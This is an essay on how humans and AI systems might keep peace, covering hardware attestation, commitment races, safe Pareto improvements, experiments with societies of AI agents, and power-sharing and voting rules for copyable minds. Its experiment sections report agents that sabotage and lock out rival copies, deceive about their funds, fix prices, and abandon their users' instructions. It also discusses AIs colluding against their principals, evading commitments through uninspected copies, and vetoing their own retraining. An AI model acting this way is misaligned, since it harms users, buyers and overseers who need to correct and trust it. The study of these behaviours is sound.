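Some chips support hardware attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The chip produces a signed record of the software it loaded at launch, and a distant party can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys before trusting the machine.

Even when attestation works perfectly, it proves which code a machine loaded but not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version. The user must also trust the manufacturer, and trust whoever has the machine not to attack it physically. That trust may be reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it is much less reasonable for two kinds of mind that fear a war.

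A treaty would also need more than attestation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. These include cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained and counters that record how many calculations a chip performs. Ansari cites one estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips.

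Rivals might be able to build chips they both trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could contribute its own security processor to every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so a secret flaw in one would not be enough to cheat. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in every thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With only ten tampered devices, the chance would be 1%. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

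Humans and AIs could each build one of the processors. This would protect humans only as long as they could understand the AIs' designs and make chips that AIs couldn't defeat.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can also make promises in a way that people can't, by showing each other their code. In the prisoner's dilemma about arming, each side gets 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do, while a side that arms alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each side must submit a program that reads the other's program and then decides. Both submit this one:

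*If the other program is identical to this one, do not arm. Otherwise, arm.*

The programs match, so neither side arms and each gets 3. If one side switched to any other program, its opponent would arm, and the side that switched would get at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program, so this is a program equilibrium, and it holds without a court or repeated dealing.

This program is brittle, because a single extra space in the other side's code makes it arm. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has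 a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore guarantees that a proof exists, so both cooperate.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that run their opponent's code to see what it does, instead of relying on proofs. Each program occasionally acts without simulating, which prevents an endless loop of simulations within simulations.

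Reading an opponent's code has been difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and every program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models have made it easier to predict from a program's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But these programs were short and weren't written to fool the reader. When the researchers had models write programs to play against each other,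 models instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead.

Glass replaced code with short strategies in plain English. In each round, one player could split a sum equally with another or keep it all. A language model read both players' strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy required. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. With the amounts Glass used, being wrongly refused a share reduced a player's score about five times as much as wrongly giving one, so strategies needed to be easy to understand. The game guaranteed that players followed their published strategies, but nobody can take that for granted outside a game.

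### The race to commit first

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

The same can happen in bargaining. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the pot is worth 100, and war costs each side 10, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Each side can lock in a demand for 58 before it learns what the other has done, or it can wait. If only one side locks in, the other accepts the remaining 42, which is better than war. If neither does, they split the pot evenly. If both do, their demands add up to 116 and they fight. A's payoff comes first:

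| | B locks in | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in** | 40, 40 | 58, 42 |
| **A waits** | 42, 58 | 50, 50 |

A side does better by locking in if it thinks the other is less than 80% likely to do so. In one equilibrium, each side locks in 80% of the time, so they fight 64% of the time and each gets 43.6 on average, less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents who care only about consequences will give in to threats they can't change, so each has a reason to commit before the others do, and therefore before it has thought carefully. In his example, two AIs alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet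 and go to war. In the division of 100 units, A would see B's claim to 38.2 as bullying, and B would see A's claim to 66.7 the same way.

One objection is that humans rarely carry out ruinous threats, partly because they have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself for life by changing its code, and that some threats might be too devastating for reputation to matter. Another objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would see the trap. It plausibly would, but it would still have an incentive to lock in. In the table, both sides can know everything about the game and still lock in. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious.

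Being able to read each other's programs doesn't prevent such clashes either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant expects the other to give way to a program that always demands its employer's favourite slot, both submit such a program, so the meeting never happens and both employers get 0.

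### Ways out of the race

One remedy is a cooling-off period in which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own, though the sides might then compete over who withdraws last. Another is to make clashes less destructive. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggested penalties that grow with the overlap between demands. In the reader's example, two sides that each claimed 51% would both end up with 47% instead of going to war.

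The model in that post is meant to describe the whole process. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to a program that will bargain for them. Before that, each can partly bind itself, for example by promising never to accept less than half. Each can also think longer, develop better ways to make commitments, and open or close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments. Alice might close her channel so that Bob gains nothing by making an early threat, but Bob might do the same to her. Once both know which programs they face, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if the demands are incompatible.

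Unlike most earlier work, the model allows the AIs to commit at different times and in stages. It also doesn't assume that they will reach an equilibrium, so both may wrongly expect the other to give way. This makes its account of how a war could start more realistic. But it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, which leaves out two of the main causes of war in Fearon's theory. It is a framework for studying remedies and does not yet predict how often bargaining would fail.

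The most researched remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the sides bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a simulated war. The sides bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. In the table, a lottery at even odds for the whole pot would raise the value of a clash from 40 to 50 for each side, and the sides would not have to agree on what is fair.

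The lottery brings back the problem of keeping terms. The loser would get nothing by honouring the result but could expect 40 by fighting, so both sides would have to bind themselves beforehand. By making a failure to agree less harmful, the lottery may also encourage tougher demands. A side that locks in a demand for 58 can expect 50 instead of 42 if the other side does the same, and 58 instead of 50 if it doesn't. If a side hardened its demands for this reason and then met an opponent that had never accepted the lottery, the two would go to war. DiGiovanni discusses a safeguard under which each side makes only the demands it would have made if it had known that the other would refuse the lottery. Researchers disagree about whether this is necessary.

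*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) deals with the incentives more directly. In its version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player also has a third move that would give the pair 8 in total, but would never choose it on its own. The players agree to use that move and share the proceeds after some results, and to avoid the worst crashes. Every payoff then becomes half its old value plus 2.5. A crash gives each player −2, mutual swerving gives each 4, and a lone darer still gets 5 while the other gets 3. Because the same formula changes every payoff, each player's reasons for daring or swerving stay the same, so both should play as they would have before, and neither ends up worse off.

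Often several such improvements are available, and the sides may disagree about which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common but also tended to make choosing among them harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate a failed bargain at least up to the worst payoff it could get in any efficient deal. In the meeting example, the assistants would fall back on the third slot and get 1 each. That is better than 0, but a coin toss between the first two slots would have given them 2 each on average. The proof assumes that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different opponents, which would be very hard with a large neural network.

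A surrogate goal may require less of this checking. It is an extra goal given to an AI so that threats will be aimed at something harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. For example, an AI might care slightly more about a worthless sculpture than about its owner's factory. A blackmailer would then threaten the sculpture, and if bargaining failed, the factory would survive. DiGiovanni warns that a developer's well-meant rule against an AI changing its values without human approval might leave the AI unable to adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available.

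### Whether AIs are better at this than humans

AIs have some advantages over people in making promises. People judge each other's intentions from speech and expression, and use treaties and audits when the stakes are high. An AI could show its code, or build a negotiator that can only follow published instructions. Attestation could then show that a machine loaded the published code.

The weak point is inferring behaviour from code. FairBot's promise is credible because FairBot is a few lines of logic. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't show what the model will do in a crisis. Attestation proves which model is running, but not whether it will keep an agreement.

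An AI can also escape its promises in ways that a person can't. Its owner may retrain it after the inspection or swap in another model. It could bind one copy and leave another free on a machine that nobody inspects. Its promises are therefore only as reliable as the control over all the hardware it might run on. A large enough shift in power could let the stronger side replace the chips and seize the collateral.

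Agreement between AIs therefore looks easier than agreement between AIs and humans, since humans have no source code to publish. But Levine warns that AIs able to read each other's source code could also collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could neither copy nor detect.

Humans could still bind themselves through machines and institutions. In Saklakov's model, the AI has to believe that humans won't use the off-switch without cause. A switch that needed keys from several independent parties would make this more credible, and AIs could inspect it. They would also have to be confident that humans had not hidden a second switch.

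## What experiments with societies of AI agents show

Writers disagree about whether peace between unlike minds depends mainly on the minds or on the rules they live under. Researchers can test this on a small scale in simulated societies of AI agents, by changing either the model that runs the agents or the rules while holding the other fixed.

### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI kept the rules fixed and ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with the same ten jobs, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. The agents could move between more than 40 places, talk, publish blogs, pay each other and steal. Their energy ran down constantly, recharging took credits, and an agent died when its energy ran out. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents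 could add rules or penalise a member if 70% of votes were in favour.

Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth town mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
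| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

A low crime rate was neither necessary nor sufficient for a town's survival. The Grok town died out within four days, amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other, but they failed to do what they needed to stay alive, and all died within a week. In the Gemini town everyone survived, although crime was still rising on the last day.

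The Claude town had flaws that its crime record doesn't reflect. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI regards as rubber-stamping. It also had the most confirmed deception of any town. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that it had some.

All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but the numbers varied. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and don't treat the results as a ranking.

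The agents' instructions partly encouraged conflict. They told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict". Every agent had to keep up its influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so. They also warned that physical violence was a crime. The towns therefore tested how each model handled mixed messages as well as how peaceful it was.

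### Behaviour in mixed company

The mixed town had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Grok changed the most. In its own town, 4.6% of its actions broke the rules against violence, theft and arson, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5%.

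Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. They think the more law-abiding agents may have restrained the Grok agents. The rates also fit another explanation, that Grok agents mostly fight when other Grok agents provoke them, and so fought less when there were only three of them.

The evidence that other agents' bad behavior made Claude agents behave worse is much weaker. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, but the paper reports only three such crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is too few to establish a trend.

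The model also explains only part of what happened. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, fewer than the company does. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of those crimes, and the third committed three. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so the difference must come from their jobs, their experiences or chance.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, but by then seven of the ten agents had died, according to Emergence AI's account. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the plateau is poor evidence of this because so few agents were left to commit crimes or suffer them.

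### Copies with incompatible orders

Agents of the same kind can fight. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of one Claude model incompatible instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

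Every model turned to sabotage. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though all three were following orders. They disrupted each other's work, disguised what they were doing and tried to lock each other out of the shared machine. An agent could win outright by locking out the others, so the setup rewarded attacking first.

The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that made a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. In some of these episodes, however, one agent had won by force before reversing what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force sooner, so greater ability doesn't by itself make agents more peaceful.

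In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers still accepted the result. This resembles the proposal to settle a dispute by a simulated war, and it worked without outside enforcement. But the losers kept the peace by abandoning their users' instructions, and the users might not have wanted them to do that.

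In the two studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agents in the town that had no crime, yet it was one of the two models that fought hardest over the program. Its peacefulness depended on the situation. The town's agents had written bans and could vote, while the agents in the programming task had conflicting orders. The model mattered too, because Mythos 5 usually made peace in the programming task and Sonnet 4.6 did not.

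The truces are weaker evidence about unlike minds because all three agents in an episode were copies of one model, so each could probably guess how the others would respond to an apology or an offer. Anthropic also tested only its own models.

### When agents think alike

Agents that think alike can also cause trouble. When Anthropic asked 30 copies of a model to build a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for their part of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected together, which hurt everyone. In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

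A society made up of one kind of mind could therefore fail all at once, because its members are likely to make the same mistakes. This is an argument for plurality that doesn't depend on fairness. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different experiences and won't all be Claudes.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers kept peace among themselves in a way that would have made buyers pay more. If AIs sold most of what humans need, friendly relations among the AIs could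 be bad for humans.

Copies can reach agreement without a leader, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each round, both agents picked a name from the same list of ten letters. They each gained 100 points if their picks matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group. Even so, groups running on each of four models settled on a single name, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

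In this experiment, AI agents created a shared convention through local interactions alone, which lends some support to Schelling's idea of focal points. Some conventions were also fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name. With one model, a single such agent in a group of 48, or about 2%, could be enough to make the group switch. With another model, overturning the stronger convention took 67%. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. Where the threshold is low, anyone who can easily add a few copies committed to a rival convention could change the conventions of a whole society.

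Every group in that study ran on a single model, which probably made agreement easier. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the naming game with other models and concluded that a shared preference for certain names accounts for much of the agreement. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups running on seven of the eight models still reached a convention every time, but they took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. Groups running on the eighth no longer reached one reliably. Minds of different kinds might not share such preferences, so they would have to rely more on trial and error.

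### The same agents under different rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents and their incentives fixed and changed only the rules of trade. Four buyers valued a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is 120 (70 + 45 + 5), reached when the three buyers with the highest valuations trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Each market ran for five periods, with a single model playing every role.

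The same agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain when they all submitted sealed offers and a central rule matched them, but only 56.4% when they had to bargain in random pairs. Results under three other sets of rules fell in between. The four models' averages across all five sets of rules ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5, so the rules made at least as much difference as the choice of model.

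No set of rules was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% with sealed offers but only 35% in an auction in which agents acted one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in that auction, at 81%, but achieved only 33% when bargaining in pairs. So if different kinds of minds share a market, rules that suit one kind may serve another badly. The agents could not steal or fight, so the experiment shows how rules affect the gains from trade, but not whether they prevent violence.

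Rules that work for people may also fail with AI agents. Bin Tareaf tested this with a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four agents received 20 points each and chose how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every agent, or 1.6 points to the group. Contributors got back less than they put in, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. In one version, agents could also spend 1 point to take 3 points from another agent.

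Among people, the option to punish usually raises contributions, because free riders expect to lose points. Among the AI agents, it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest drop equaled 53% of the points each agent received. Contributions tended to fall most among the models that spent the most on punishment, and they did not change for the two models that never punished anyone.

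Punishment also had less free riding to correct. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of eleven models contributed more by the end even without punishment. The twelve models studied were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models might punish more sensibly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about theories like Hadfield and Weingast's, because punishment by ordinary members keeps order only if offenders respond by behaving better.

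### Sharing a lake

Other experiments give agents a shared resource that they can destroy by overusing it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can safely take 10 tons each a month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each took 12, the stock would fall to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they would empty the lake in the third.

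The agents chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had taken and then talked. Most of the models never kept the lake and two similar resources going for a full year. GPT-4o, the best of them, did so in 53.3% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to agents not working out the later effects of their catches. Agents did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and they overused the resource less when they could talk.

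Another experiment in the same study introduced a different sort of agent. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing. A fifth then joined with instructions to care only about its own profit, and the others had no power to exclude it. The survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

Later researchers gave the agents more elaborate institutions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders, who could guide the discussion but not set anyone's catch. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A law that won a majority vote took effect automatically, so nobody could ignore it. Laws could limit catches, move fish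 between members or permanently expel a member.

Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, so five agents needed 35. When the lake could safely supply 50, the group's chance of lasting all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. The increase is promising, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Rehm could not rule out that it was random.

Laws barely helped when food ran short. In the harshest version, the safe catch fell to 28, enough for exactly four agents. The group avoided starvation in none of the 40 runs without laws and in one of the 40 with them. The agents often proposed expelling members but nearly always voted against it. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate only to 15%. A shared reserve of 100 units worked better, with 11 of 40 groups succeeding, ten of them without losing anyone. Letting agents reason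 longer also produced 11 successes, but all involved removing members.

This suggests that good rules do the most for peace between kinds of mind when there is enough for everyone. If one kind's growth left too little land or energy for the rest, a fair voting system might only decide who loses. Saving resources before a shortage could do more to prevent conflict than improving procedures during it.

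The agents' votes also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. In a separate test of the same expulsion law with small changes, the law won 8% of votes when a preview named the agent it would remove, but 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named nobody. Most agents who voted for the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

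### A few steady cooperators

A reliable cooperator can help a group, just as a greedy newcomer can damage one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran 108 public goods games with ten agents each. Some groups included one or two simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

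Without these programs, contributions typically started at around 55% and then declined. One steady cooperator among the ten stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose. Showing agents each individual's contribution had about the same effect as adding one cooperator.

The effect mostly disappeared when the agents joined new groups. After ten rounds, each agent played one more round with nine strangers and no steady cooperator. Agents from cooperative groups generally gave no more than the others. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if its earlier group had included two steady cooperators and had made contributions public. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm.

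However, the final round was a demanding test. Each agent kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game, and it played a single round with strangers, who would have no later chance to reward generosity. Many people who cooperate with their neighbours would also give less in that situation. If peace requires only good behaviour among minds that keep dealing with each other, steady cooperators may be useful even if they never change anyone's values, though the peace would then last only as long as they stayed.

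### How far the results carry over

All of these agents act on prompts, and small changes in a prompt can matter more than the rules of the game. In Bin Tareaf's study, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Telling agents to be self-interested eliminated cooperation in two other models. In Rehm's test votes under severe shortage, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time if a note mentioned their duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time if it told them to put themselves first.

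This makes it hard to infer from any of the experiments what a kind of mind is like. But real AI agents also act on instructions from companies and users with their own interests. If one sentence can make a cooperative agent selfish, peace between AIs may depend largely on the people who write the instructions, at least while agents remain this easy to steer.

The agents also have little at stake. A simulated death has no effect on a language model outside the game, and although Project Deal used real goods, the sums were small. The agents may be more restrained than a mind that truly wanted to survive. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a test with 540 agents, 141 of which could stay solvent only by taking a lot from a resource. Taking that much would have harmed nobody else, yet none of the 540 chose the maximum, and between 22% and 32% of the agents under financial pressure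 went bankrupt. Bargaining theory assumes parties that pursue their own interests, so such agents are a poor test of it.

But the Claude agents fought over the program even though they had nothing of their own to gain. An ordinary instruction to finish a job was enough to start the fight. So the lack of a survival instinct, which some writers find reassuring, would not by itself keep AI agents from fighting.

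*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found that human players vary widely in their willingness to cooperate, while simulated players often vary less. The same study found that different families of models cooperate in markedly different ways. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of rule enforcement, likewise holds that the model behind the agents shapes their society. Bin Tareaf found no model that cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. It is therefore uncertain how well human history can predict what AI societies will do, or how well AI societies can predict how humans would respond to them.

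Most of the groups had three to 24 members, usually copies of one model. Agents in groups that small can often keep track of each other, as Ostrom's farmers could, but millions of agents could not. The mixed town comes closest to testing whether different kinds of mind can live in peace, but its published figures come from a single run with no human members.

The members of these groups also had roughly equal powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier research and proposes a simulation in which one agent can seize the whole shared pool. But Goldstein's argument for expecting war rests mainly on shifts in power, which even this simulation leaves out. Peaceful results among evenly matched agents are therefore weak evidence against it.

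## Sharing power, dividing territory and leaving

Human groups that have just fought a civil war have far more at stake than simulated agents do, and many have had to find terms that keep either side from ruling the other. They may govern together, divide the territory, or let people move to the community they prefer.

### Governing together

In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist Arend Lijphart tried to explain why the Netherlands had stayed a stable democracy even though its Catholics, Protestants and secular citizens had separate parties, schools and newspapers. His answer was that their leaders shared power instead of competing for all of it. The system, which he called consociational democracy, has four elements:

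- A grand coalition brings the leaders of all the main groups into one government.
- A mutual veto lets each group block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- Proportionality gives each group seats, public jobs and funds in line with its size.
- Group autonomy lets each group run its own affairs, such as its schools.

A power-sharing government for humans and AIs might include both in the cabinet, let AIs veto forced retraining and humans veto the sale of farmland to data centres, and leave AIs to decide who may read whose memory.

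Power sharing among humans has a mixed record. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power Sharing*, credit Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and, so far, Belgium with long periods of stability, but not the other four classic cases, Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia. In Lebanon, a 1943 pact gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim population then grew faster, the state never held another census, and the dispute over shares was one of several causes of the civil war that began in 1975. A similar formula involving AIs might go out of date in months rather than decades.

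In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiations between 1945 and 1998, and distinguished political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing. In a later book, they concluded that the strongest settlements shared or divided power in all four ways.

Newer data supports this less clearly. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*, coded 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 for power-sharing in politics, the economy, the army, the courts, the civil service, and commissions or similar bodies. Each additional area of power-sharing was associated with about a 17% lower risk of renewed conflict over the next five years, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only commissions showed a clear association, with a risk about 64% lower. In absolute terms, agreements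 that gave the rival groups seats on commissions, and no other share of power, were 8% more likely to survive than agreements with no power-sharing.

Commissions are independent bodies that take over a contested task from politicians. Fontana and colleagues suggest that they help because they often start work early, bring in people from outside the warring parties, and let leaders blame someone else for unpopular compromises. This explanation is plausible, but the finding that commissions help needs confirmation. Even if none of the six kinds of power-sharing had any effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would appear to work.

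The dataset also records only what the parties promised. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, Hoddie and Hartzell (2003) found that among 16 agreements to share or divide military power, the prospects for peace were significantly better where the parties fully carried out the military terms. But sides that already trust each other will find it easier to merge their armies, so full implementation may be partly a sign of peace as well as a cause.

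*Peace for our time* argues that power-sharing deals reduce violence only among the groups that sign them, and that quarrels over the spoils can split a rebel movement and start a new rebellion. Similarly, a settlement with three companies' AIs would give a fourth company's AIs no reason to keep the peace, and being left out might give them a grievance.

Critics of Lijphart also argue that his system entrenches the divisions it is meant to manage. Politicians with guaranteed seats need votes only from their own group, and can often win them by being the least willing to compromise. Horowitz (2014) describes a rival approach, centripetalism, which uses electoral rules to reward moderates who build coalitions across groups. For example, candidates who need second-choice votes from another group have a reason to avoid offending its members.

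Dividing power among fixed groups can exclude people who belong to none of them. Bosnia's 1995 constitution reserves the three seats in its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, because neither could stand for election. A constitution that listed "humans" and "AIs" would have the same problem with an emulation of a human brain, or with any kind of mind that appeared later.

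Some differences between humans and AIs, such as the human need for food, would remain under any constitution. But humans and AIs could still share political loyalties. An AI that runs a hospital may agree with its human colleagues on most issues but only rarely with an AI that trades shares. Guaranteed seats for each kind would give politicians little reason to build on agreement between humans and AIs.

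### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

Proportionality assumes that groups change size slowly. Suppose a country has a million human voters and 1,000 AI voters, and the number of AIs doubles every month. After ten months, 1,024,000 AIs can outvote the humans on everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a majority would control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

The table gives the AIs' share of the vote under four rules, if the number of humans stays constant.

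| Rule | At the start | After 10 months | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 0.1% | 50.6% | Almost 100% |
| Half the votes for each kind | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At most one doubling every ten years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.6% |
| Copies share their original's vote | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Giving each of two kinds half the votes effectively lets each veto the other's proposals. At the start, one AI has as much influence as 1,000 humans. After the number of AIs has doubled every month for twenty months, there are about a billion of them, and one human has as much influence as 1,000 AIs. The rule also moves the problem from counting copies to counting kinds. A company could alter a model slightly and demand a separate share of the vote for it, and each new veto makes decisions harder. If each kind independently approves 80% of proposals, two kinds will both approve 64%, but ten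 kinds will all approve only 11%.

Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept limits on their own reproduction similar to limits on copying, even though such limits may seem harsh. If humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely step in, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to deposit enough money to cover the child's needs. One contributor to *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a discussion of democracy among brain emulations, doubts that limits on copying would hold, because anyone rich enough to run copies will want them. The country would then end up with either a huge majority of unlicensed copies who can't vote or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally represses. A limit on copying also only postpones the AI majority, as the table shows.

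Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that whoever makes copies should share a vote with them. The 1,024,000 AIs would then have 1,000 votes between them, and nobody could gain influence by copying. This is probably the best of the three remedies for exact copies. An unregistered copy would have no vote, so the government would not have to hunt for unlicensed ones.

But the rule doesn't cover a new model that a company trains from scratch, because it has no original to share a vote with. Giving every new model a full vote would let companies gain votes by training thousands of slightly different ones, while giving them none would permanently exclude new kinds of mind. Copies also become less alike over time. An AI that has lived and worked separately for fifty years could reasonably object to holding a thousandth of a vote, just as a human could object to sharing one vote with all their cousins.

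It may be unclear how many voters there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that "one person, one vote" assumes citizens are separate and easy to count, whereas an AI could split into many copies and merge them again. It could become a thousand voters just before an election and merge back into one afterwards. For criminal law, Arbel and colleagues proposed a test that treats copies as one agent if each is satisfied when any of them gets its way. The same test might help in counting voters, but it would give AIs a reason to pretend that their copies disagreed.

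All these remedies separate voting power from numbers, which can leave a powerful group with little reason to keep to the constitution. If a billion AIs ran most of the economy and the army but held 0.1% of the vote, they could take far more by force than the constitution gave them.

### Separate territories

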